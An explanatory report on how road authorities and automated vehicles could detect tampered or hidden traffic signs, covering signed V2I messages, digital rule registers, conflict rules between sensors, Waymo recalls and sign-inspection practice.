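People may notice stickers on a stop sign and report them, but an altered infrared code could stay in place for years without anyone noticing. Sayin and colleagues point out that such codes also give attackers more freedom. Anyone who tampers with a sign's face usually wants it to look normal to people, which limits the changes they can make, but that limit does not apply to a code that people cannot see or interpret.

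Honest mistakes would also be harder to find. Residents will probably complain within days if a sign shop prints "55" on a sign meant for a 35 mph street. But if the sign reads 35 and the shop adds the code for 55, drivers will see nothing wrong, and a signature will make the wrong code look trustworthy.

Cars with code readers could help inspect signs. ITS International suggested in its article on the Michigan trial that a car could alert the control center when it detects no code where there should be one. This would reveal covered codes and missing signs, but only on roads where such cars travel, and it would not reveal a forged code that decodes correctly but has no digital signature. Before buying coded signs, a road authority would therefore need handheld readers for its maintenance crews and a rule that someone scans each code when the sign goes up and compares it with the sign's face.

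## Sending the same rule by radio or from an official register

If someone steals a coded sign, the code goes with it, so vehicles can then learn the rule only from another source. A road authority can broadcast the rule by radio from the roadside or publish it in an official database that vehicles download.

### What the owner of a sign can announce

Public agencies decide where stop signs and signals go, so they can also provide authoritative information about them, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *WIP: Infrastructure-Aided Defense for Autonomous Driving Systems*. A roadside transmitter could broadcast the coordinates of a stop sign, and a car whose camera had missed the sign would detect the mismatch.

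Luo and colleagues found eight published attacks that hide signs, four that create false ones, and three that change how a vehicle reads a traffic light. Radio announcements could help a car detect any of these, but they help most against hiding, because the car can still stop for an announced sign that its camera has missed. If the camera detects a sign that was not announced, the car has no way to confirm from the radio that the sign is real, just as it can't confirm a sign missing from its map.

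Delay is a minor obstacle. The two common kinds of vehicle radio, DSRC (a relative of Wi-Fi) and C-V2X (which comes from cellular technology), can both deliver a message within 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 2.7 meters. Because a stop sign doesn't move, the transmitter can also send the message early. Luo and colleagues give the example of sending it 200 meters ahead, which gives a car at 60 mph 7.5 seconds of warning and 80 meters more than it needs to stop gently. The car must know its own position to stop in the right place.

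Roadside help is harder to provide when the attack concerns moving objects or the car's own position, because the authority then needs accurate cameras or lidar at the roadside. Luo and colleagues consider a car 2.12 meters wide in a narrow lane of 2.7 meters, which leaves 0.29 meters on each side. A roadside system that corrects the car's position therefore has to locate it to within 0.29 meters, or the car may leave its lane.

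The researchers tested this with roadside lidar on a road more than a kilometer long. The better of two detection models had a median error of 0.68 meters, and the other 0.82 meters. These figures understate the error, because in each frame the researchers used whichever detected object was closest to the car's true position. On a 12-foot (3.66-meter) US highway lane, the same car would have 0.77 meters on each side. The better model's error would fall within that margin in more than half of the frames, which is still far too few to steer by.

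None of this affects signs and signals, because the authority already knows where they are and needs no sensor to find them. Roadside help is therefore a realistic defense against attacks on signs and signals now, but not yet against attacks on a car's estimate of its own position. It also gives attackers a new target, because any car that uses it accepts data from outside.

### From the signal to the car

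V2I messages are best developed at traffic signals. The signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, switches the lights and sends their state to a roadside unit, a radio on a nearby pole. The unit broadcasts two messages. The signal phase and timing message gives the color for each movement and the time until it changes, typically ten times a second. The map message describes the intersection's lanes and links each one to its signal group. A car needs both, because it can't apply "signal group 4 is red" without the map message showing which lanes group 4 controls.

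The roadside unit signs the timing message, according to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint program of US road agencies. The map message can be signed there or elsewhere. Signing it elsewhere is safer if the unit's own credentials do not also cover maps, because someone who takes over the unit then cannot sign a false map of the intersection.

The usual signature method is the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The unit holds a private key d, which is a large secret number, and publishes a public key Q = dG, where G is an agreed point on a curve whose points can be added together. To sign a message with digest z, a number computed from its contents, the unit picks a fresh random number k and calculates

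r = the x-coordinate of kG, and s = (z + rd)/k

with all arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. The car then checks whether the x-coordinate of (z/s)G + (r/s)Q equals r. For a genuine signature it does, because the sum is ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG. If anyone alters the message, z changes and the check fails. A forger would need d, and no published method can work it out from Q in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

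The car also has to know that Q belongs to a real roadside unit, so the unit attaches a certificate, a short file in which a certificate authority vouches for the public key. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* describes how the car follows a chain of such certificates up to an authority it already trusts. The department has retired its prototype of this system, and commercial providers now issue the certificates. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes a similar chain in Europe, where one authority enrolls a device and another authorizes its messages.

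Before using a message, the car should check that:

1. the signature matches the message and the public key
2. every certificate in the chain is genuine
3. the certificate is current and permits this kind of message
4. the certificate is not on a list of revoked ones
5. the content is recent and possible

A certificate states what its holder may send, so the third check can stop someone from using a stolen car radio to imitate a traffic signal, even though the radio's certificate is genuine.

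### Revoking a roadside unit

Suppose an attacker takes over a roadside unit and uses its key to sign false messages. Cars that notice something implausible, such as greens for two conflicting movements, can report the unit and attach its certificate. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, set out what follows:

1. A misbehavior authority collects the reports and decides whether the unit is at fault.
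2. It asks the issuer of the certificate which request the certificate came from.
3. It passes the answer to the registration authority, which blocks the unit from getting new certificates and looks up the others it still holds.
4. It adds a short identifier for each unexpired certificate to the revocation list, then signs and publishes the list.

A car that has not received the latest list will keep accepting the false messages. The Pooled Fund Study says that certificates last only a week, so the car should start rejecting the false messages within about a week even without the list, unless the unit already holds certificates for later weeks. A week is still a long time at a busy intersection, so the authority should switch the unit off as soon as it learns of the false messages.

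Brecht and colleagues assume that every vehicle can store at least 10,000 entries of the revocation list, about 400 kilobytes. Beyond that, a vehicle would have to drop less important entries. In 2018 they left how to detect misbehavior to ongoing research. Their design also had no way to undo a revocation, so a wrongly revoked unit would have to enroll again from the start. An attacker who got inside the system could use this to silence many honest units at once.

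Their risk assessment found that hacking the certificate system would not endanger life, because the messages considered in the assessment only warn a driver. That reasoning does not apply to an automated driving system that brakes or proceeds in response to a message with nobody watching.

### Valid signatures on false messages

A message with a valid signature can still be false. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management in Vehicular Ad* (2026) lists known attacks in which authorized users send false content or attackers rebroadcast old messages. A rebroadcast message has a valid signature, so the car has to reject it by its timestamp.

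The signal controller itself may be wrong. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, examined three controllers whose source code is public. Developers had tested two of them on real signals, one in Helsinki and the other in Orlando. Gao and Liu found 17 flaws. In their test setup, anyone who could reach the controller's network could trigger four of the flaws without a password. Seven arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a fault. In one test, two conflicting movements had a green light at the same time. In another, a bad setting cut the time for pedestrians to start and finish crossing from ten seconds to five.

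The software ran on test computers, without the separate hardware monitor that normally catches conflicting greens in a signal cabinet. The tests show that a controller can accept a well-formed command and produce an unsafe result, but not that drivers on a street would have seen both greens.

A radio message is a poor check on a traffic light when both depend on the same controller. If the controller wrongly turns the light green, the roadside unit also signs a message reporting the light as green, so the car's camera and radio agree on the wrong signal. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent sources. If an attacker changes only the data that goes to the radio, the lamp remains correct and a car can notice the difference.

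Software can catch some false messages before they reach a car. *SECREDAS* (2023) describes a demonstration in which a hacked intersection broadcast green for every direction. A roadside unit detected the conflict, warned nearby road users and sent the signals a request to blink. This kind of check cannot catch false messages that are consistent with each other, such as ones that swap red and green between the two streets.

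### Blocking the messages

An attacker can also stop messages from arriving. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) studied whether aggressive human drivers make such attacks more dangerous. They simulated a South Carolina street where a transmitter parked at one intersection sent junk messages faster than a car's radio could process them. The automated vehicles relied on radio alone to know whether the light was red, so the results overstate the danger to a car with working cameras.

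The radio channel lost many messages even without an attack. When 10% of vehicles were connected, 61% of the signal messages arrived. At 90%, only 26% did, because so many vehicles were transmitting, and the attack reduced this to about 18%. The simulated car treats the signal as lost after half a second without a message, which means five missed in a row. If losses are independent, the chance of missing five consecutive messages is 0.9% at 61% delivery, 22% at 26% delivery and 37% at 18%. Heavy use alone could therefore cause many of the gaps that an attacker would try to create.

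Under attack, vehicles that kept driving after losing the signal ran 1.7 times as many red lights, while those that made a controlled stop showed no significant increase. Some of the vehicles that tried to stop still crossed on red because they lost the signal too late. A car at 30 mph needs about 50 meters to stop gently, including half a second to notice the loss and another second to react.

Rules that do not change are much harder to block this way. A car approaching a stop sign needs to receive only one message, at any point on its approach. If a transmitter announces the sign once a second over the last 200 meters, a car at 30 mph has about 15 chances to receive it. Even if only 18% of messages get through, the chance of missing all 15 is about 5%. A car that downloaded the rule the day before does not need the radio.

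### Official registers of rules

A rule register is an official digital record of which traffic rules apply where. It suits permanent rules better than a radio at every sign, because vehicles can download the rules for a whole region in advance.

England is building an official register of road rules. Councils make many of these rules through traffic regulation orders, legal documents that set speed limits, ban turns or close streets. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central store of these orders in a standard format, free for anyone to use. The department describes a digital order as an extract of the legal order and "not a legal document", so if the two differ, the original order prevails. The department's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* does not guarantee that the data model behind the service is free of errors or covers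 every kind of order.

The register also leaves out rules that do not come from orders, such as the general 30 mph limit on streets with lamps, which an Act of Parliament sets directly, and ordinary stop signs, which need no order. A vehicle could therefore use the register to detect a tampered speed limit sign where an order sets the limit, but not a hidden stop sign.

The register may also lack existing orders. A supplier quoted by Highways Magazine expected it to include only new and changed orders, because no funding had been announced to convert old ones. If a car found no entry for a street, the street could then have either no special limit or one set by an old order that had not been converted.

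The legal duty to publish traffic orders as open data has been slow to arrive. The Department for Transport's *Traffic regulation orders*, its response to a consultation, proposed that authorities publish all types of order this way. The data service opened for public testing in December 2025, after a private trial with more than 30 organizations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025). TransportXtra also reported an earlier open letter in which companies complained that the expected date had slipped from July 2025 toward 2026. Section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which gives the power to require the data, came into force on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

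That power still needs regulations to take effect. In *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, updated on September 29, 2026, AppyWay expected the regulations to go before Parliament soon and councils to have about 12 weeks to comply afterward. AppyWay, which sells software for digital orders, describes the Act as already making them a legal requirement, but the department says the Act lets ministers impose that requirement.

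Other countries have partial equivalents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 24315, a series of standards on managing electronic traffic regulations. The series describes how authorities could supply trustworthy digital rules to vehicles, but it contains no traffic rules itself.

In the United States, the Work Zone Data Exchange is a voluntary format in which road agencies publish the location, lane closures and reduced speed limits of roadworks. It covers the temporary changes that stored maps tend to miss. Plans for roadworks often change, so the format lets an agency mark a start time as verified or estimated.

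Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit and warns about exceeding it. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958, carmakers can take the limit from cameras, map data or both. In the regulation's road test, the system must be right over at least 90% of the distance driven. That is accurate enough for a warning the driver can override, but a system that is wrong for one kilometer in ten would be a poor way to check whether someone has altered a sign.

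| Source | Coverage | Update delay | Legal standing | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's digital orders | Orders made by councils and other authorities, probably only new and changed ones at first | Potentially live for temporary orders; otherwise depends on the authority | Extract; the original order prevails | Public trial; mandatory use awaiting regulations in late September |
| ISO 24315 | None of its own | Set by whoever runs a register | Voluntary standard | In development, in several parts |
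| US work-zone feeds | Roadworks of agencies that take part | Varies by feed | Information only | Voluntary |
| EU speed assistance | Roads that the carmaker's maps or cameras cover | Depends on the carmaker and its map supplier | Advice; the driver stays responsible | In all new cars |

A register can also spread an error much further than a sticker on one sign can. Someone who steals a publisher's login could change the limit on every road in a county, for every car that downloads the data. The authority should therefore digitally sign the register, log each change and require a second person to approve unusual changes.

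### What is on the road, and what it costs

Radio messages help only if cars can receive them. In January 2017, the US government proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Carmakers therefore have no federal duty to install the receivers that cars need to pick up a road authority's messages.

In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission cut the band reserved for vehicle messages from 75 megahertz to 30. In November 2024, it chose C-V2X and gave operators of the older DSRC radios two years, until around the start of 2027, to switch or shut down, so some authorities have to replace equipment that is newer than the signs beside it.

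Few signalized intersections had radios when the US Department of Transportation began its 2024 deployment plan, which aimed to equip a quarter of those in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. A 2014 study for state highway officials put the average cost of a site at roughly $50,000, more than half of it for the connection to the authority's network. At that price, a $60 million annual budget would equip 1,200 of the more than 300,000 intersections with signals each year. Stop signs are far more numerous, but they do not each need a radio. Bello and colleagues assume a roadside unit can reach vehicles a kilometer away, so one at a signal could announce the stop signs on surrounding streets.

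A register costs much less. The English government is paying each highway authority £37,000 toward the change, about £5.9 million in total, according to AppyWay. In the United States, that would equip perhaps 150 intersections with radio. The comparison is inexact because the payment excludes the cost of the central service and may not cover all of a council's expenses, and because a register cannot show when a light will turn red.

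China has invested in roadside equipment on a larger scale. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Chinese technology company Baidu was testing equipped intersections in several cities and had demonstrated a vehicle driving itself using only roadside sensors. In 2024, the government chose 20 cities and city groups for a pilot program, running to 2026, that links vehicles, roads and cloud computing. Its goals included connecting more than 90% of the signals and signs in the pilot areas to a network. If the cities meet that goal, they will be a good place to learn whether sending signs' rules to vehicles works at scale.

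### Signatures that will have to change

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key d from the public key Q and so forge ECDSA signatures. NIST plans to phase out the weaker versions of ECDSA after 2030 and all of them after 2035, as Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication*. Replacement signatures are much longer, which limits their use both over radio and on printed signs.

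During the changeover, messages would carry both an old and a new signature so that every car could check one of them. Yoshizawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which sending both signatures halved the channel's capacity once about 30% of vehicles did it, even with the most compact of the new signature standards. They propose replacing the new signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender has a valid signature without sending it. The table gives their results for the status messages that cars broadcast, with times measured on a commercial vehicle radio.

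| New signature | Message with both signatures | Message with a proof instead | Time to sign | Time to sign and make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-512 | 2,765 bytes | 1,644 bytes | 2 ms | 81 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | 6,516 bytes | 1,644 bytes | 4 ms | 83 ms |
| SPHINCS+ (small version) | 16,108 bytes | 1,644 bytes | 4,880 ms | 4,960 ms |

The proof saves space but takes time to make and check. A car that sends ten messages a second has 100 milliseconds for each, and making the proof takes up most of that. Checking one takes 11 milliseconds, so a radio that checks them one at a time can handle about 90 a second. That is enough for the messages of nine other cars, and a busy intersection has many more cars than that.

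A more basic weakness is that Yoshizawa and colleagues use Bulletproofs, a proof method whose security against forgery depends on the discrete logarithm problem, the same kind of problem that protects ECDSA. A quantum computer that could forge ECDSA signatures could therefore forge the proofs too. The scheme shows that a short proof fits the radio channel, but it would need a different proof method to protect against quantum attacks, the reason for replacing ECDSA.

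Roadside units could adopt the new signatures more easily than cars. If a signal message with an ML-DSA-44 signature were 6,516 bytes long, sending it ten times a second would take 0.52 megabits per second, about 9% of the 6 megabits per second that Brecht and colleagues give for the channel. A dozen cars sending messages of that size at the same rate would fill it. A stop sign announcement sent once a second would need less than 1%. Registers are easier still, because one long signature can cover an entire file. Authorities could therefore move their own messages and registers to the new signatures before cars switch.

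An authority buying roadside units now should insist on radios that can take a new signature method through a software update. The certificate system also needs to be able to change methods. Brecht and colleagues do this with "electors", independent parties who can vote to replace the system's root authority and can each use a different signature method. With 2n + 1 electors, the system can survive the loss of n of them, so cars could still learn which new root to trust if one method proved weak.

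## What a vehicle should do when its sources disagree

A register entry or a radio message gives a vehicle a second source for the rule on a sign. The vehicle then needs a conflict rule, which determines what it does when the two sources differ. A bad conflict rule can make two sources work worse than one.

Suppose a camera misses 3% of real stop signs, a register omits 2% of them, and these errors are independent. The table shows four simple ways to combine the two sources.

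| Conflict rule | Real stop signs missed | If a sticker hides a registered sign | If a billboard shows a false sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | 3% | Vehicle drives on | Vehicle stops |
| Follow the register | 2% | Vehicle stops | Vehicle drives on |
| Stop if either reports a sign | 0.06% | Vehicle stops | Vehicle stops |
| Stop only if both do | 4.9% | Vehicle drives on | Vehicle drives on |

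The last rule misses more signs than the camera does alone, because an error in either source cancels the stop. Following the register does well in this table, but the vehicle would miss every stop sign that a road crew put up that morning. Stopping if either source reports a sign misses the fewest signs, but lets anyone who can fool one source stop the vehicle.

### Four conflicts and their causes

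A vehicle cannot usually tell from the conflict itself whether someone has tampered with anything. Each of the main cases has ordinary causes too.

| Conflict | Ordinary causes | Possible tampering | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen but unregistered | New or temporary sign | False sign, or a real one moved from elsewhere | Stop at a junction or roadworks; elsewhere, slow down and look again |
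| Sign registered but unseen | Branch, dirt or glare; the authority has removed the sign | Theft, stickers or projected light | Stop |
| Code and face at odds | Misprinted code; misread face | Stickers on the face; forged code | Follow the stricter rule if it is plausible for that road |
| Signal dark but message green | Failed lamps; a camera that catches flickering LEDs while they are off | Disabled lamps; false message | Treat the junction as an all-way stop |

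In the last case, the vehicle should stop even if the message is genuine. Drivers on the cross street see dark lamps and take turns, so a car that drives through on a green signal only it received could hit one of them.

### How likely is the missing sign?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a registered sign is really there when the camera does not see it. Suppose that 98% of the stop signs in the register exist on the road. The camera misses a real stop sign 3% of the time, and where there is none, it correctly reports none 99.9% of the time. Then

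P(sign | registered, unseen) = (0.98 × 0.03) / (0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.0294 / 0.0494 ≈ 60%

Counting 10,000 register entries gives the same answer. Of these, 9,800 are for real signs, and the camera misses 294 of them. The other 200 are wrong, and the camera correctly reports no sign at nearly all of those. It therefore reports no sign at about 494 places, and 294 of them have a stop sign. Both the camera and the register are right far more often than they are wrong, but when they disagree, the register is slightly more likely to be correct.

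These figures cover ordinary errors only. If 1% of stop signs also had a sticker that always hid them from the camera, the camera would miss about 4% of signs, and the probability that the sign is there would rise to 66%. If the vehicle knew that this sign had such a sticker, the camera's failure to see it would not be evidence that it was missing, and the probability would go back to 98%. The possibility of a hiding attack is therefore a reason to trust the register more.

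### Why the vehicle should still stop

A 60% chance might seem too close to even to settle the matter, but running a real stop sign is much worse than stopping for one that has gone. If M is the cost of missing a sign, N is the cost of a needless stop and p is the probability that the sign is there, stopping is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (M + N)

If a vehicle judges a stop sign 60% likely to be real, it should stop unless a needless stop is more than about one and a half times as bad as running a real sign. If running a real sign is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, driving on has an expected harm equal to 60 needless stops, compared with 0.4 for stopping. The vehicle should then stop whenever the sign is more than about 1% likely to be real.

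The opposite conflict occurs when the camera detects a stop sign that the register doesn't list. Suppose that 2% of junctions with no registered sign have one anyway, and that the camera detects 97% of real signs and reports one where there is none 0.1% of the time. The probability that the sign is real is then about 95%. In the middle of a block, where perhaps one place in 10,000 has an unregistered stop sign, the same detection gives a probability of only 9%, which is still well above the 1% threshold.

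### A car that anyone can halt

A vehicle that always chooses the most cautious interpretation when its sources disagree is easy to stop. Someone could put up one of Ma and colleagues' false signs in the middle of a block, or place a traffic cone in front of a robotaxi, as people in Denver have done. Manufacturers generally program automated vehicles to stop when unsure, according to Fortune (2025).

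Engineers describe this as a trade-off between safety and availability, the share of time a system can do its job. But losing availability can also reduce safety, because a stationary car can block an ambulance and a car that brakes suddenly can cause a crash behind it. Suppose a car at 30 mph brakes at 7 meters per second squared for a false sign, and the next driver is one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if the second car brakes equally hard, it hits the first at more than 20 mph. If the first car brakes at 3 meters per second squared instead, the second driver has room to stop.

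The harm a vehicle assigns to a needless stop should therefore depend on the road. On a freeway, a needless stop might be a fifth as harmful as missing a real sign, instead of a hundredth. The threshold for stopping would then be 17%, so a vehicle that judged a sign 9% likely to be real would keep going. A vehicle that assigns the same low harm to needless stops on every road will brake on freeways for pictures of signs.

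Slowing down is often better than stopping or driving on. At 15 mph, a car needs 7.5 meters to stop gently, compared with 30 meters at 30 mph, so it can get closer and look again before it has to stop or continue. The closer look also weakens some attacks, such as the 2018 stickers, which hid a stop sign much less often at close range.

A vehicle can also err toward keeping traffic moving. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and set off again before it had turned off its flashing lights or folded its stop arm. The report mentions that Waymo designed the system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which may have contributed. In November 2026, NHTSA began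 examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Closed lanes and the wrong priority

Conflicts over closed lanes have caused Waymo more trouble, even without adversarial patterns. On April 11, 2026, one of its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix, and five more did so on April 19. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

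Failing to recognize a construction zone is a perception error, which more sensors or better roadworks data might prevent. Ranking priorities wrongly is a fault in the conflict rule. A vehicle with that fault could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them because its software ranked something else as more urgent.

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and by June 29 all of those that could drive without a human had the new software. The update improved recognition, ranked construction zones above other freeway hazards, and made a vehicle slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and to let remote staff help more when a vehicle entered a construction zone.

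The remedy was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. Separately, a vehicle tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy and offering no freeway trips.

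### When an officer overrules the light

Some conflicts are about authority, so better evidence about the signs cannot settle them. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, the camera's readings of the light and the officer are both correct. Traffic law generally ranks an officer's directions above a signal, and the vehicle has to apply that ranking.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November 2026, also for 4,488 vehicles, over junctions where a person directs traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from its view, according to Claims Journal. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before filing the recall.

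A rule for handling conflicting sources also needs to cover how long an instruction lasts. A stop sign still applies when a truck blocks the camera's view, and cars that store signs allow for this. An officer's signal to wait should also outlast a brief obstruction, but if the officer has left, a car that keeps waiting will block the junction. It seems safer for the vehicle to obey a wait signal until it can see that the officer has left or changed the signal, and to let a go signal expire quickly.

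Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light is not an officer. A vehicle that obeys anyone with a raised hand is easy to misdirect, but one that demands proof may ignore a real emergency. The vehicle can reduce the risk by checking for cross traffic whatever the instruction, and by obeying signals to stop more readily than signals to go, though anyone can then stop it with a hand signal.

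NHTSA has said it is speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that these standards should require manufacturers to identify situations where ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary conditions, and to demonstrate what the vehicle will do. Such demonstrations would let a regulator test a conflict rule without reading the software. Tsipursky also wants limits on what remote staff can authorize, and a log of what they do. The standards should also include cases where someone causes the conflict deliberately, since a rule that works for honest errors may be easy to exploit.

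### Dark signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a sensible rule that needs no radio message. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some vehicles sent remote staff a request for confirmation and waited for an answer before proceeding.

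This worked until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some vehicles stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo says not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic.

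The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that someone had to retrieve a vehicle by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, one of them delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since only 829 robotaxis were there.

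Referring every disagreement to a person is reasonable for one car but impractical for a large fleet. Suppose each of 4,488 vehicles passed 200 registered stop signs a day, with the error rates in the Bayes example. The camera and register would disagree about 44,000 times a day. At 30 seconds each, remote staff would need about 370 hours a day to answer them. An attacker who caused many disagreements at once could also overwhelm the staff.

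Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its vehicles request confirmation less often. Under Bayes' rule, marking a region raises the prior probability that a dark signal there has no power, so the vehicle needs less confirmation. A false blackout mark would affect every Waymo vehicle in the region, but they would still have to treat each dark signal as a four-way stop.

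### Sources that fail together

The power cut also shows why it matters whether failures are independent. One substation fire put out many signals, and the vehicles' requests for help overwhelmed the remote staff they relied on. This is a common-cause failure, like a faulty signal controller that sends the same wrong state to both the lamp and the radio.

In the first table, two independent sources both miss a real stop sign 0.06% of the time (3% × 2%). If a tenth of the camera's misses had a cause that also kept the sign out of the register, both sources would miss it about 0.35% of the time, nearly six times as often, although neither would be less accurate.

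Two sources can be wrong for the same reason. If a carmaker builds its map from images taken by its customers' cars, a branch or sticker that hides a sign from one car may also have hidden it from the cars that made the map. In a majority vote, the camera and map would then outvote an official register that correctly lists the sign. If a road crew puts a stop sign at the wrong corner, the camera, the code on the sign and any register compiled by surveying existing signs will all show a stop at that corner. A register compiled from the ordinances would reveal the mistake.

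Digital signatures can also create a common cause. If an authority uses one private key to sign its codes, its radio messages and its register, a thief who steals the key can forge all three. A false rule would then look well supported because all three sources agree on it. Separate keys, held by different staff on different systems, would prevent a single theft from doing this.

Two sources can also fail together without a shared cause. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo vehicle with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision required several conditions at once. The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the perception software gave the pole a low damage score. Either source could have kept the car away had it been correct. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles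 and corrected both the software and the map by June 6. The report identifies no cause for both errors, so they may have coincided by chance, which becomes more likely as a fleet drives more miles.

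## Inspecting signs and finding tampering

Even when a vehicle handles a tampered sign correctly, the sign is still there for the next vehicle. The road authority has to find and repair it, but the federal rules on sign upkeep mostly concern whether drivers can see signs at night.

### What authorities check now

The MUTCD sets minimum levels of retroreflectivity, which measures how much of a car's headlight beam a sign returns toward the driver. The white letters on a stop sign have to return at least 35 candelas per lux per square meter and the red background at least 7, and the white has to be at least three times as bright as the red. FHWA requires each authority to use a method designed to keep signs at or above the minimums. An authority that does so complies even if some of its signs fall short. It may exclude parking signs and a few other types from its method.

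FHWA's *Sign Retroreflectivity* lists five accepted methods, and an authority can develop another if an engineering study supports it.

| Method | What the authority does | Does someone check each sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Night inspection | A trained inspector judges signs from a moving vehicle | Yes |
| Measurement | A worker or an equipped vehicle measures the returned light | Yes |
| Expected life | Replaces each sign at a set age | No |
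| Blanket replacement | Replaces every sign in an area at set intervals | No |
| Control signs | Monitors a sample and replaces the rest when the sample fades | Only the sample |

Authorities most often replace signs based on their expected life, according to *The effects of damage on sign visibility* (2016). An authority can therefore meet the brightness rule without anyone looking at a particular sign for years. FHWA says that authorities using blanket replacement must still repair vandalized signs in the meantime, but FHWA sets no inspection interval and does not require an inventory. Without an inventory, an inspector may not notice that a sign has been stolen, especially if the post is gone too.

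None of the five methods tests whether a car's software can read the sign. A stop sign with a few adversarial strips on it still reflects plenty of light from the rest of its face. Under the maintenance guidance in Part 5 of Wisconsin's edition, agencies should consider driving automation systems as well as drivers, but the guidance includes no test for this.

Inspectors also miss some of the faults they are looking for. For *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues rode with North Carolina crews on night inspections in early 2005, then measured 1,057 signs by day. Judged against the federal retroreflectivity minimums proposed at the time, the crews' accuracy ranged from 54% to 83% in different parts of the state. They rejected only about half of the 19 older red signs that measured below 7 units. The crews had not been following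 the proposed minimums and had tight budgets, so trained inspectors today might do better. A small sticker on an otherwise bright sign is still easy to miss from a moving truck at night.

### How often people damage signs

Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) estimates that vandals damage one in ten Iowa signs each year and that vandalism costs US taxpayers about $414 million annually. It counts stealing signs and knocking them down as vandalism.

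North Carolina's figures are lower. From the state's spending on signs, Immaneni and colleagues estimated that it replaces 4.7% of its signs each year because of damage. Their figures for the causes suggest that people ruin about 3% of signs a year, or roughly 29,000 of the state's 970,000, and that nature causes the rest of the damage. More than 60% of the replacements for damage began outside the inspection program. Police, residents and road crews probably reported many of these signs, which suggests that complaint lines are important for finding damage. But people are less likely to report a stop sign that has a few strips on it and is still readable.

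The researchers also give a field estimate of 2.37% a year, but this is the 40 damaged signs divided by the 1,681 that crews inspected. Crews visited some roads only every two or three years, so part of that damage had built up over more than one year.

In 2012, a vehicle with cameras and lidar recorded more than 97,000 signs along 6,000 miles of Utah state roads, and a trained operator reviewed the images. Almost 7% of the signs were damaged, and vandals had damaged about 1.5% (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*, 2017). The images could not show signs that were already missing. In one Wyoming district, 55 of the 476 signs due for replacement in 2024–25 were missing and 53 were vandalized or destroyed, according to WYDOT's *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety* (2024).

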